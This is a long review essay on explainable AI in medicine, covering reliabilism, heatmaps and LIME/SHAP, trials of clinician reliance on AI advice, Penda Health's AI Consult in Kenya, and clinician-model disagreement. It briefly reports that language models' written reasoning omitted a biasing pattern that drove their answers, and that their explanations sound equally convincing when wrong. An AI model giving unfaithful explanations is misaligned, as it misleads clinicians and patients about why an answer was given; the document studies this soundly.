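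The third premise is strongest when the output is a recommendation. *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that recommends chemotherapy. Someone has decided how to weigh a month of extra life against a month of nausea, and neither the doctor nor the patient can find out what they decided. The premise is weaker when the output is only a probability, because the doctor and patient can still make all the value judgments themselves, as in the watch repairer case.

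Funer also wrote before doctors could question language models. A doctor can now ask a model why it favors a diagnosis and get a relevant reply in seconds, so the objection that doctors cannot question an output no longer applies to every system, though the reply may not be worth anything.

### A record of reliability

Durán and Jongsma defend the view that a doctor can do without the reasons. They call it computational reliabilism, and it runs as follows:

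1. A belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer cannot follow the process.
2. People can establish that an algorithm is reliable from the outside, without seeing its inner workings.
3. So a doctor who has this outside evidence is justified in believing an opaque algorithm's output.
4. A justified belief about the patient does not settle what to do, so the doctor must still deliberate before acting.

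The fourth step brings them closer to Funer than the papers' titles suggest. Both hold that treatment decisions need discussion, but they disagree about whether a doctor who cannot explain a diagnosis is justified in believing it.

The outside evidence consists of what Durán calls reliability indicators. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) sorts them into three groups:

- **Technical robustness:** how well the developers designed, built and maintained the algorithm.
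- **Scientific practice:** whether the algorithm implements accepted theory, and how experts assess it against established knowledge.
- **Social construction of reliability:** how different communities come to accept the algorithm and its results. Ferrario and colleagues include here public debate, stress tests and other scrutiny that lets people challenge an algorithm and correct it.

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, judges an algorithm's reliability by its use and maintenance as well as its design, so a developer's test results are not enough if a hospital then uses the algorithm carelessly. *From understanding to justifying*, which applies the theory to forensic evidence, allows occasional errors and even low predictive accuracy as long as the algorithm is reliable overall.

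Overall accuracy can be misleading for an unusual patient. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers test a skin classifier on 950 light-skinned and 50 dark-skinned patients. It classifies 874 of the light-skinned patients and 30 of the dark-skinned patients correctly, for an overall accuracy of 90.4%. The more relevant figure for a dark-skinned patient is 60%, and because it is based on only 50 patients, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 46% to 74%. If the test included no patients with albinism, there is no figure for them. Epistemologists call this the generality problem. Every judgement belongs to many kinds of process, each with its own success rate, and reliabilism alone does not determine which rate counts. A narrower group matches the patient more closely but provides fewer cases for measuring accuracy.

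A reliable model can also become unreliable when conditions change. Véliz and colleagues describe a model that has correctly learned to suspect serious cancer in patients from a postcode with a toxic factory. Five years later the factory closes and the model starts to overdiagnose. Nobody notices, because a patient who had a harmless tumor removed looks just like a patient whom surgery cured. The paper argues that only randomized trials would expose the overtreatment, and that Durán and Jongsma's indicators would not.

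A defender can answer that regular audits are themselves an indicator, but an auditor has to know what to look for. Someone who could see that the model used postcodes would know to test it again when the factory shut. The clinicians whom Winter and Carusi watched at the British referral center had helped to query the data and train the screening program, so they were in a good position to say which patients it might fail. Knowledge of what drives a model's outputs can therefore be evidence about where its record applies, and the two camps are less opposed than they sound. But this only works if explanations of the model are accurate.

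### Heatmaps, rankings and written reasons

A heatmap colors the parts of an image that most raised the score for a diagnosis. A common method, Grad-CAM, uses a late layer of the network, where each unit responds to some visual pattern. It calculates how much the score would rise if each pattern were a little stronger, and colors the places where the most influential patterns appear. The heatmap shows the doctor which area raised the score, but not which feature of that area did. Color over a mole could reflect its border, its shade or a hair lying across it.

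Durán and Jongsma object that the program that draws the heatmap is also opaque, so the doctor still relies on a program they cannot trace. This is a strange objection for reliabilists to make, because by their own standard nobody needs to trace the heatmap program if its maps are shown to be reliable. Researchers can test that by blanking out the colored region and checking whether the model's score falls.

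Two popular methods, LIME and SHAP, rank the variables in a patient's record by their influence on a model's prediction. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the record, runs the model on each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. SHAP takes the difference between this patient's prediction and the average one and divides it among the variables. *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer* warns that such rankings do not establish a biological mechanism or a cause. In the pneumonia data, a faithful ranking would list asthma as lowering the risk of death. An expert reviewing the model needs to see this, but a tired doctor could take it to mean that asthma protects patients. The rankings can also be unstable. London, whom Funer quotes, notes that a small change in a seemingly unrelated part of the data can produce very different weights.

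The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks developers should avoid the problem by building readable models, which she believes could in principle replace any opaque model. According to *Putting explainable AI in context*, London replies that readable models often take far longer to train.

Sometimes a language model writes the explanation for another system's output. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025), Xu, Hu and colleagues had GPT-4V explain a skin classifier's predictions. These explanations could not show how the classifier had worked, because GPT-4V had access only to its conclusion, not to the process behind it. When the classifier mistook an unusual but benign mole for melanoma, the explanation matched the mole's shape, color and border to the textbook signs of melanoma.

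A language model can also explain its own answer, but the explanation is not a record of how the model reached it. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions in which the correct option was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, and their written reasoning did not mention the pattern. A doctor can check the facts in an explanation, but cannot conclude from its fluency that the answer came from good reasoning.

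*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a reader multiplies the weight of a piece of advice by exp(λ*q*), where *q* is how persuasive the explanation is and λ is how strongly the reader responds to persuasion. People tend to hesitate when they explain something they are unsure of, so *q* is some guide to the accuracy of their advice. If a language model writes equally fluently whether it is right or wrong, *q* is the same in both cases, and the explanation increases the weight of good and bad advice by the same factor.

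### Do explanations expose a wrong prediction?

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues ran the best-known early test, a vignette study (an experiment on written cases) published in *JAMA* in December 2023. They asked 457 American hospital clinicians whether patients with sudden breathing failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some of the predictions the clinicians saw came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased, for instance to favor pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Heatmaps could have exposed this bias by highlighting thin bones, which are a sign of age and not of pneumonia. Without predictions, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Biased predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

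Xu and colleagues then tested several kinds of explanation. They asked 623 laypeople to tell melanomas from harmless moles, and 153 primary care physicians to name a wider range of skin diseases. Khanna and colleagues gave 257 Chinese medical students 15 prescribing questions with advice from GPT-4o, which was right 73.4% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points an explanation added to accuracy, compared with the prediction alone. For the *JAMA* trial, it compares ordinary with biased models, and for Xu and colleagues, it covers written explanations.

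| Experiment | Participants | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| *JAMA* trial, 2023 | Hospital clinicians | +1.5 | +2.3 |
| Xu and colleagues | Laypeople | +4.8 | −6.5 |
| Khanna and colleagues | Medical students | +6.3 | −4.9 |

For the students, explanations produced a net gain of 3.3 points, because the gain on the 73% of questions where the model was right outweighed the loss on the others. If the two effects stayed the same size, explanations would do net harm only with a model that was right less than 44% of the time. But when the model was wrong, competent students who had been suitably unsure of themselves lost the most, 12.4 points. Showing the model's uncertainty did not help. When the advice read "70% B, 30% A" instead of plain "B", a wrong explanation led to a loss of 6.6 points instead of 3.1.

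In the skin experiment, by contrast, wrong predictions hardly changed physicians' accuracy, whatever explanation came with them. Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected the physicians. They may be correct, since medical students on the same cases followed the model more, whether it was right or wrong. But physicians working alone put the right disease first in only 11.5% of cases, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much. The written reasons did help physicians' confidence match their accuracy better, even when the model was wrong. Laypeople had no such benefit. They found explanations more convincing when these were vague or generic, according to MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*.

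*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 111 medical students who had not yet started their main clinical rotations answered 25 exam questions. The researchers randomly assigned them to work without help, with correct AI explanations, or with plausible explanations that the researchers had written to mislead. The groups scored 21%, 23% and 9% respectively, according to *Study*, a news report on the trial (Solan, 2026). In the misled group, 70% of the wrong answers were the option that the explanation favored, against 25% in the group without help. Both kinds of explanation raised the students' confidence by about the same amount, and the misled students were as sure of their wrong answers as of their right ones.

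The harm is believable, but it was probably so large partly because every misleading explanation was wholly wrong. The missing benefit is harder to understand, since the students readily followed wrong explanations but gained almost nothing from right ones, while Khanna's students did gain. In *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, an editorial on the trial, Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026) point out that the students had no supervision and that ready-made answers may discourage them from working a problem through. The material may also have been too hard for them to judge any explanation, as 21% is about what guessing would score on questions with five options.

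Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report the most encouraging result in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases with scans. Those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without the model's help. A bare diagnosis, or a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, made no clear difference. The researchers conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists spot the model's errors.

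Their figures on how often radiologists followed the advice support this only in part. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, 80.0% of the radiologists who saw the list followed its top entry, against 30.4% of those who saw the reasoning. This large difference is a reason to be careful with lists. But radiologists who saw little more than a diagnosis followed it 30.6% of the time, so seeing the reasoning did not help radiologists reject more wrong diagnoses. The instruction to reason step by step had also made GPT-4 more accurate, 80% against 75%. On the cases where the model was equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning gave no significant advantage.

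So explanations mostly make people follow the model more, which helps when the model is accurate. None of these experiments gives solid evidence that explanations help clinicians catch a wrong output. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old models now. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but their explanations for the remaining ones are presumably at least as convincing.

### Which decisions need reasons

Khanna and colleagues conclude that systems should sometimes withhold information, for example by showing an explanation only when the model's confidence is unusually high. They contrast this with the European Union's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output. They may be right about accuracy, but Funer's patient wants an account of the decision and would be owed one even if explanations did nothing for accuracy. A hospital could hide a model's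 written reasons from the doctor during diagnosis and still have to give the patient reasons afterwards.

Funer proposes sorting decisions by how much they depend on values. Those that are "medical in the narrow sense" could be based on opaque outputs, much as doctors now rely on guidelines, while the others would need a traceable process. This is a sensible start, but it matters just as much whether anyone can check the outcome. A track record of accuracy is enough to justify using a program that flags retinas for a specialist to examine, because its output is a factual claim, the specialist soon confirms or rejects it, and the clinic can re-examine a sample of the patients it cleared.

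Stopping life support is at the other extreme. Funer lists it among the decisions with the most at stake for the patient. The model's track record is also suspect, because patients whose treatment stops usually die, and a model that wrongly predicted death would appear to have been right. For this decision, a doctor should have reasons that colleagues and the family can examine without the model.

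Sometimes a patient badly needs an explanation, but a brief one is enough. Kathryn was refused painkillers because of her opioid score. She needed only a list of the prescriptions behind the score, not the formula, because the list would have shown that some were for her pets.

Many decisions involve both a prediction and a choice of treatment, and each needs its own evidence. If the network had a good record among women like Mary, her doctor would be justified in believing its estimate of a 92% cancer risk, but that record alone would not justify recommending the removal of both breasts. For that, the doctor would need evidence of how well each treatment works in women at high risk. Mary could ask about that evidence and weigh it against her own wishes.

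## Reliance: following good advice and rejecting bad advice

Explanations mostly make clinicians follow a system's advice more often. Whether patients benefit depends on which advice clinicians follow. Researchers call reliance appropriate when clinicians accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice.

| | Clinician accepts the advice | Clinician rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
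| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

Researchers can fill in this table only once they know the true diagnosis, so a sensible decision can still count as a mistake. Suppose the system is wrong two times in three when a certain warning sign appears. A doctor who overrules the system whenever the sign appears is doing the right thing, yet a third of those decisions will count as under-reliance. The table is therefore more useful for judging a clinician's habits over many cases than for judging any one decision.

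Some researchers use a looser standard, under which people should match how much they rely on an AI to its accuracy, as in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*. A doctor can meet this standard and still follow bad advice and reject good advice. Suppose a system gives the right advice for 80 of 100 patients, and a doctor accepts its advice for 80. If those are the same 80 patients, the doctor has handled every case well. If the doctor instead accepts all 20 wrong pieces of advice and rejects 20 right ones, the acceptance rate is the same but the doctor has mishandled 40 patients.

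In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of failure, rejecting good advice and following bad advice, in 46 physicians. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease. They then saw the answer from CORA, a language model that searches guidelines and a textbook and shows the passages it used, and could change their own. Over 736 decisions, their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

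In 171 of these decisions the physician was initially wrong and CORA was right, and the physician switched to the right answer in 110 (64%). In 48 decisions the physician was initially right and CORA was wrong, and the physician kept the right answer in 31 (65%). The physicians could therefore tell good advice from bad to some extent, since always following CORA would have given the right answer in all of the first group and none of the second. But these two rates determine whether a physician using CORA outperforms CORA alone, and they were too low to exceed CORA's own accuracy of 87.5%.

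### Trust, approval and reliance

Reliance is what a clinician does with a particular piece of advice. It differs from trust, which is an attitude towards a system, and from approval of a product, which is a willingness to keep using it. People can trust or like a system and still not act on its advice, or act on it for bad reasons.

Early in 2025 Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, gave half its clinicians AI Consult, a tool in which a language model checks their notes and shows a red alert when it finds a serious problem. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, report that all 36 clinicians who answered a survey said the tool had improved their care. At the start, clinicians with the tool left a red alert unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same rate as colleagues who could not see the alerts. At the end, when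 Penda ran the survey, clinicians with the tool still left one unresolved in about a fifth of visits.

Stated trust can also rise for no good reason. Chanda and colleagues cite an experiment in which citations made people trust a language model's answers more, even when the researchers picked the citations at random. A hospital therefore has to look at its staff's decisions to know whether they use a system well, because a satisfaction survey will not show this.

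### When clinician and system are both wrong

The reliance table leaves out what the clinician thought before seeing the advice, so it hides false confirmation, in which the clinician and the system agree and both are wrong. The table counts this as accepting wrong advice, even though the advice did not change the clinician's decision.

Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024) show how common this is in *Reply to*, which answers a critique of an earlier skin cancer experiment. In the experiment, 109 clinicians judged whether images showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. At least two weeks later, they judged the same images again with a classifier's output and an explanation of it.

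| First diagnosis | Classifier's output | Cases | Final diagnosis right | Final diagnosis wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 853 | 795 | 58 |
| Wrong | Right | 359 | 199 | 160 |
| Right | Wrong | 146 | 82 | 64 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 150 | 19 | 131 |

The clinicians switched from a right diagnosis to the classifier's wrong one 64 times. False confirmation, in which the classifier's output matched a wrong diagnosis the clinician had already made, was about twice as common, at 131 cases. So when a clinician and the classifier ended up with the same wrong diagnosis, the clinician had usually made the mistake before seeing the output. Under-reliance was the most common error, with 160 cases in which clinicians kept a wrong diagnosis although the classifier had the right one.

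Some of these changes are noise, because people do not always give the same answer when they see the same picture twice. In 58 cases, clinicians abandoned a correct diagnosis even though the classifier had given the same one. Noise cannot explain most of the false confirmations, though, because the clinicians did not change their minds in those cases.

Better handling of disagreements would not help with false confirmation, because the doctor and the system agree. Correlation neglect can make matters worse, since a doctor who takes the agreement as confirmation is less likely to order the biopsy that would expose the mistake. In the CORA experiment, the physician and CORA both started out wrong in 44 decisions, though not necessarily with the same wrong answer, and the final answer was wrong in all 44.

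### Why clinicians accept bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion with too little checking. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) recounts that in 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military and explained the bias as a problem of attention. People are especially likely to skip checking when they already have a lot to think about.

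Attention is only part of Grote and Berens's explanation of over-reliance on algorithms in clinical decisions. They name four causes: false expectations, miscalibrated uncertainty, a lack of explanations, and the social and technical setting in which clinicians use the algorithm. Later studies have produced evidence on all four.

Doctors can rely far too much on a system if they expect it to do as well in their own clinic as it did elsewhere. *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* (Prelaj, Miskovic and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that uses routine clinical and blood data to predict whether immunotherapy will control a patient's lung cancer. Its AUC was 0.71 for patients from the hospitals that had supplied the training data, but 0.55, barely better than guessing, for patients in Chicago, whose data the developers had kept out of training.

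Correcting people's expectations of AI seems to help somewhat. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, non-experts who were warned about AI errors were less likely to pick up an AI's bias in a simulated medical task. But Chanda and colleagues cite a study in which flawed advice from a language model lowered clinicians' accuracy even though they had been trained in how AI works.

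When doctors' confidence is poorly calibrated, they can't use it to tell when they are making a mistake. *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a 2021 pilot study, gave general practitioners made-up AI advice about skin problems. When the advice was wrong, the share of correct diagnoses fell by 24 percentage points and the share of correct treatment plans by 29, but the doctors' confidence in their decisions rose by 5.7 points.

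A doctor who gets no explanation has little to check, but the CORA experiment suggests that something resembling evidence can be worse than no explanation. The physicians judged whether each cited passage supported CORA's answer. When CORA was wrong and they saw no support, they kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one passage supported the wrong answer, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. Chanda and colleagues think that a passage can be about the right disease and drug without showing that the answer is correct, and that physicians did not reliably notice the difference.

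These numbers are small, and the physicians' ratings of the passages may partly be an effect of trusting the answer rather than a cause of it. The physicians saw CORA's answer before rating the passages, so those already convinced by it may have rated them generously. An experiment that randomly varied citation quality could separate the two explanations. Still, no passage can really have supported a wrong answer, so the physicians misjudged those citations in either case.

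Working conditions affect whether clinicians check a system's advice. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports interviews with 20 clinicians who used a system that warns of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). One feared that many colleagues would "quickly default to having a tool tell them what to do". Grote argued in his 2021 essay that a doctor who is unsure of the diagnosis may also decide defensively, out of fear of blame, and that an algorithm's verdict makes this easier.

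Grote and Berens conclude that algorithms and clinicians both have to adjust to work well together. Grote argues in his essay that an algorithm's explanations should let doctors find its wrong diagnoses and teach novices which features of an image to look at. He proposes judging explanations by whether doctors who use them make better decisions than either doctors or the algorithm alone. He expects this test to be hard to meet because doctors are short of time and medicine often does not know enough about what causes a disease. CORA's citations fail the test because the physicians did not outperform CORA.

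The four causes explain over-reliance well, but clinicians also make the opposite mistake. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, clinicians may rely on a system too little if they trust its advice less than a person's or think it restricts their professional judgement. A hospital has to know which mistake its staff are making, because a warning that corrects one can worsen the other.

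### Novices, experts and kinds of task

Grote wrote that novices especially tend to adopt an algorithm's diagnosis, even when their own is different. The skin experiments by Xu and colleagues fit this, since medical students followed the model more than physicians did. For a novice, however, following the model is often right. Wies and colleagues compared two groups of clinicians in the melanoma experiment. With the classifier's help, errors fell from 145 to 99 in 272 cases among the 20 weakest clinicians, but rose from 26 to 38 in 205 cases among the 15 who had been more accurate than the classifier.

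The figures do not establish that the tool made the best clinicians worse. Each clinician judged only about 14 images. If the researchers ranked the clinicians by their unaided answers, as seems likely, many in the top group had been lucky the first time and would probably have done worse the second time even without help. The figures do suggest that skill at the task gives no extra protection against wrong advice. When the classifier was wrong, the best clinicians kept their correct diagnosis in 14 of 26 cases and the weakest in 18 of 24.

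Prelaj and colleagues also found that both lung cancer specialists and other physicians made better predictions about immunotherapy when they had the model and an explanation of its output. But 80 of the 100 patients came from the hospitals where the model worked best, so the study shows little about how the same physicians would have fared with it in Chicago.

The task makes a large difference, mainly because systems are wrong more often at some tasks than at others. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which pathologists examined lung tissue with and without AI. The table shows the trial's result beside those of the melanoma and CORA experiments. In the table, harm means the accuracy a clinician loses by adopting the system's wrong output.

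| Task | How often the system was wrong | Harm, as a share of all decisions | Harm, as a share of the system's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma or mole, 2024 | 19.6% | 4.2% | 22% |
| Questions on skin disease, 2026 | 12.5% | 2.3% | 18% |
| Lung tissue, 2026 | 2.3% | 0.2% | 10% |

Over-reliance did about twenty times as much harm in the melanoma experiment as in the lung trial, mostly because the melanoma classifier was wrong more than eight times as often. The pathologists in the lung trial also adopted a smaller share of the wrong outputs. This may not last in ordinary work, where a pathologist who has seen dozens of correct outputs in a row, and knows that no researcher is watching, might stop checking.

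### AI Consult in Kenya

Clinical officers, who train for a three-year diploma, provide much of Kenya's primary care. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, saw a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose and thought he had a cold. An AI tool suggested that she check his heart because his heart rate was high. She followed the advice and listened to his heart, heard a whooshing sound and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect, according to NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*.

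The yellow box came from AI Consult, a tool that sends the notes to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whenever an officer finishes a part of the patient's record. A green tick means the model found no problem, and a yellow bell marks a moderate concern that the officer may open or ignore. A red alert opens a window that the officer has to acknowledge. The officer then decides what to do.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a trial of the tool. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. They counted a treatment failure if, within 14 days, a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.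 Six Kenyan family physicians decided which events met this definition, without knowing whether the officer had used the tool.

Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds ratio was 0.77 in favor of the tool, with a 95% interval from 0.55 to 1.08. The adjustment probably reverses the direction because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. At the Kawangware clinic, for example, 329 patients saw an officer with the tool and only 24 saw one without it. The interval ranges from a 45% cut in the odds of failure to an 8% increase, so the trial neither showed a benefit nor ruled out a useful one.

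The family physicians also graded the notes from 2,000 visits. Officers with the tool had 74% higher odds of a better grade for the diagnosis and 71% higher odds for the treatment plan.

The physicians then reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated 918 of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The physicians thought the officer's response was justified in 284 cases and unjustified in 716.

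This is under-reliance on a large scale, but it fits the reliance table poorly. Officers ignored the advice entirely in only 232 responses, so they followed at least part of it in at least 484 of the 716 that the reviewers faulted. An alert from a language model can contain several recommendations, such as a malaria test, a different drug and a follow-up visit, and an officer may act on one and leave the others. Studies that record only a final diagnosis miss this partial reliance.

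Some of the officers probably had good reasons that the reviewers could not see. The reviewers worked from written records, which may not mention that a patient refused a test. In the earlier survey at the same clinics, one officer complained of red alerts for prescribing injections to patients who, according to the notes, vomited everything they swallowed. But such reasons probably do not explain most of the 716 cases.

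### Better notes, similar outcomes

Clinical officers with access to AI Consult appeared to make better decisions, but their patients did about as well as those of officers without it.

Most patients in primary care get better whatever the clinician does, as Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. The earlier Penda study found that the tool prevented about 72 treatment errors per 1,000 visits. If one in 50 of those errors would have made a treatment fail (an invented figure), the tool would prevent between one and two failures per 1,000 patients. The trial had enough patients to detect a fall from 20 failures per 1,000 to 10. For the tool to produce that fall, one in seven of the prevented errors would have had to make a treatment fail.

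The trial's senior author, Bilal Mateen, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. Two weeks is also too short to see some benefits. Finding high blood pressure may prevent a stroke years later, but it doesn't change how a patient feels after 14 days.

Better notes may also exaggerate how much care improved. The record system let officers copy AI Consult's suggestions into their notes, and a pasted treatment plan improves the record whether or not the patient receives the treatment. Agweyu and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups of officers on measures closer to the care itself, such as how often they prescribed antibiotics to feverish patients or diagnosed and treated high blood pressure. Spending on antibiotics did fall by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the 4 cents that the model cost, so the tool affected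 some prescriptions.

Patient reports are an imperfect measure of good care. In the earlier study, patients who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than patients who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%). Patients who want an antibiotic may be satisfied when they get one, and could be more likely to seek care elsewhere if an officer accepts an alert and withholds the antibiotic.

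### What coaching changed

That earlier study covered 39,849 visits to 15 Penda clinics between January and April 2025. It was a quality improvement project, not a formal trial, but Penda randomly assigned the tool to half the clinicians in each clinic. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis. Physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool rated a sample of 5,666 visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. When Penda telephoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group did not feel better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference could easily be due to chance, and fewer than 40% of patients answered.

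Notes improved in both studies, but any benefit to patients was too small to detect. The earlier study also provides evidence on how reliance can change. In the first month, Penda gave clinicians the tool and some training, and they made only 4.3% fewer treatment errors than colleagues who could not see its alerts, a difference that could be chance. Penda then appointed respected clinicians in each clinic to coach the others, and showed everyone how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, while it stayed at about 40% in the group that could not see the alerts. In the later trial, Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives to use the tool, which may partly explain why officers fully followed so few alerts.

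Too many alerts cause alarm fatigue, in which clinicians become overwhelmed and stop paying attention. Early versions of the tool raised red alerts whenever the patient's history lacked some detail, and Penda also relaxed that rule before the roll-out. During the first month, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the tool had recommended oxygen in several red alerts. The clinician may have missed the alerts rather than rejected them, because alerts did not yet appear reliably on the screen.

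Responding to the tool took time. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes in the AI group and 13.0 minutes in the other group. The 3.4-minute difference is large for clinicians like Njeri, whose team may see five or six patients an hour. In the later trial, the median was 11 minutes in both groups.

Coaching of this kind could eventually lead clinicians to accept wrong advice. Penda's measure counts every unresolved red alert against the clinician, including the few that are wrong. By the end of the project, the tenth of clinicians with the lowest rates left no red alerts unresolved. They may have corrected a real problem each time, or they may have given in to every alert, and the measure does not distinguish between the two. To find out, a clinic would have to review a sample of the alerts its clinicians followed as well as those they did not.

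A measure based on red alerts also misses the errors that the tool does not flag. The physicians who rated the visits found a treatment error in 68% of those that ended with a red signal for treatment, 54% of those that ended with yellow, and 34% of those that ended with green. The raters often disagreed about what counted as an error, so the true figure for green may be lower. But where they were right about a green visit, the clinician had made a mistake and received a signal that could reassure them.

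## Disagreement between clinician and model

In a case described by Grote and Berens (2020), a dermatologist concludes with a confidence of 0.8 that a patient has a certain skin disease. An algorithm processes the same evidence and diagnoses a different disease with about the same confidence. Grote and Berens asked whether the dermatologist should wake her superior for another opinion, or whether the superior could rightly be angry because the algorithm had already given a clear diagnosis.

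If both confidence figures were well calibrated, the dermatologist could go with the higher one and order another test if they tied. But Grote and Berens point out that neural networks are often overconfident, and that people's stated confidence can also be far from the true probability. Suppose she is right 80% of the time when she is 80% sure, while the algorithm is right only 60% of the time when its output shows 80%. If the two diseases were equally likely at the start and her errors are unrelated to the algorithm's, the odds are 4 to 1 for her diagnosis and 1.5 to 1 for the algorithm's, which together give her diagnosis a 73% chance of being right. If the track records were reversed, it would have a 27% chance, even though both confidence figures would still be 80%.

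### Why a model is not a peer

Philosophers call people epistemic peers if they are equally competent on a question and have the same evidence. In an example from David Christensen, two friends work out each diner's share of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45, and neither has reason to think she is better at arithmetic. On the equal weight view, each should now be much less confident in her own answer, while on the steadfast view each may reasonably stick to it.

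Grote and Berens take the equal weight view to favor deferring to the algorithm, but it only supports averaging the algorithm's probabilities with the clinician's. If a patient must have one of two diseases, and the dermatologist gives one 80% and the other 20% while the algorithm gives the reverse, averaging puts each at 50%. That is a good reason to take a biopsy, but not to adopt the algorithm's diagnosis.

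Two friends who get different answers to a sum can do it again on paper and compare their steps. Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, think that doctors are peers because they can similarly give each other reasons and change their minds. A doctor can't change a diagnostic algorithm's output by arguing with it, because the output depends only on the data. She could alter its settings, but she would probably keep altering them until the output matched what she already believed. The algorithm also can't take responsibility if the patient comes to harm.

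Language models have since weakened part of this argument, because a doctor can now argue with one and it may revise its answer. But it is hard to know whether the doctor's reasoning caused the revision. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* compared the advice of three language models with a specialist team's decisions about unruptured brain aneurysms. Gemini recommended intervention significantly more often than the team did when the researchers described the cases in the third person, but not when they rewrote the same cases in the patient's voice. If a change of wording can have that effect, a doctor cannot conclude that an objection was good because it changed a model's answer.

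A model's output matters even though the model is not a peer. Kempt and Nagel imagine a doctor who asks a reliable colleague for a second opinion. The colleague sends back a different diagnosis but dies before they can discuss it. Kempt and Nagel argue that the doctor may not simply adopt this diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer answer for it. But the doctor should not ignore it either. If the colleague had been right about most similar patients, the diagnosis would be a strong reason to examine this patient again.

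### Mistakes and malfunctions

In a later paper with Jan-Christoph Heilinger, the same two ethicists separate real disagreements from two simpler kinds of conflict, using the example of a doctor who works with a diagnostic system for breast cancer. For the first patient, the doctor records the wrong treatment history and the system uses the right one. For the second, the system misreads the images, and its output indicates late-stage cancer in a patient who reports no problems. The third case is a real disagreement, in which the doctor sees no cancer and the system flags an early one, but the doctor can understand how the evidence might support that reading.

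They call only the third conflict a meaningful disagreement. They think the doctor should be free to settle it, and even to be wrong, but she must have reasons for rejecting the output, just as she would need them to reject a colleague's opinion.

The doctor does not know which kind of conflict she faces, since all three begin with an output she did not expect. The distinction still suggests first checking that she and the system both started from correct information. An old blood result or another patient's scan may take only a minute to find, and finding it may end the dispute.

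### Three rules for settling it

A clinician and a model may still disagree when the inputs are correct. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) sorts the existing proposals for handling disagreement into three rules: defer to the system, let the clinician overrule it, or call a second physician.

Bjerring and Busch give the fullest argument for deferring to the system, which is that it is right more often than the clinician. Grote and Berens argue more mildly that deferring seems reasonable, especially for a novice, because developers have usually trained and tested the algorithm on the opinions of several experts.

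When a clinician and a model disagree, the model can be right far more often. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* reports an experiment in which clinicians diagnosed images, saw an AI's recommendation and then gave a final diagnosis. Their first diagnosis differed from the recommendation in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They accepted the recommendation in 395 of these and were right in 379. They rejected it in the other 104 and were right in only 33. Always following the AI in these disagreements would therefore have given the right answer at least 76% of the time, while always keeping the first diagnosis would have done so less than 10% of the time. Even the professors were right in only 11 of the 26 cases in which they rejected the advice.

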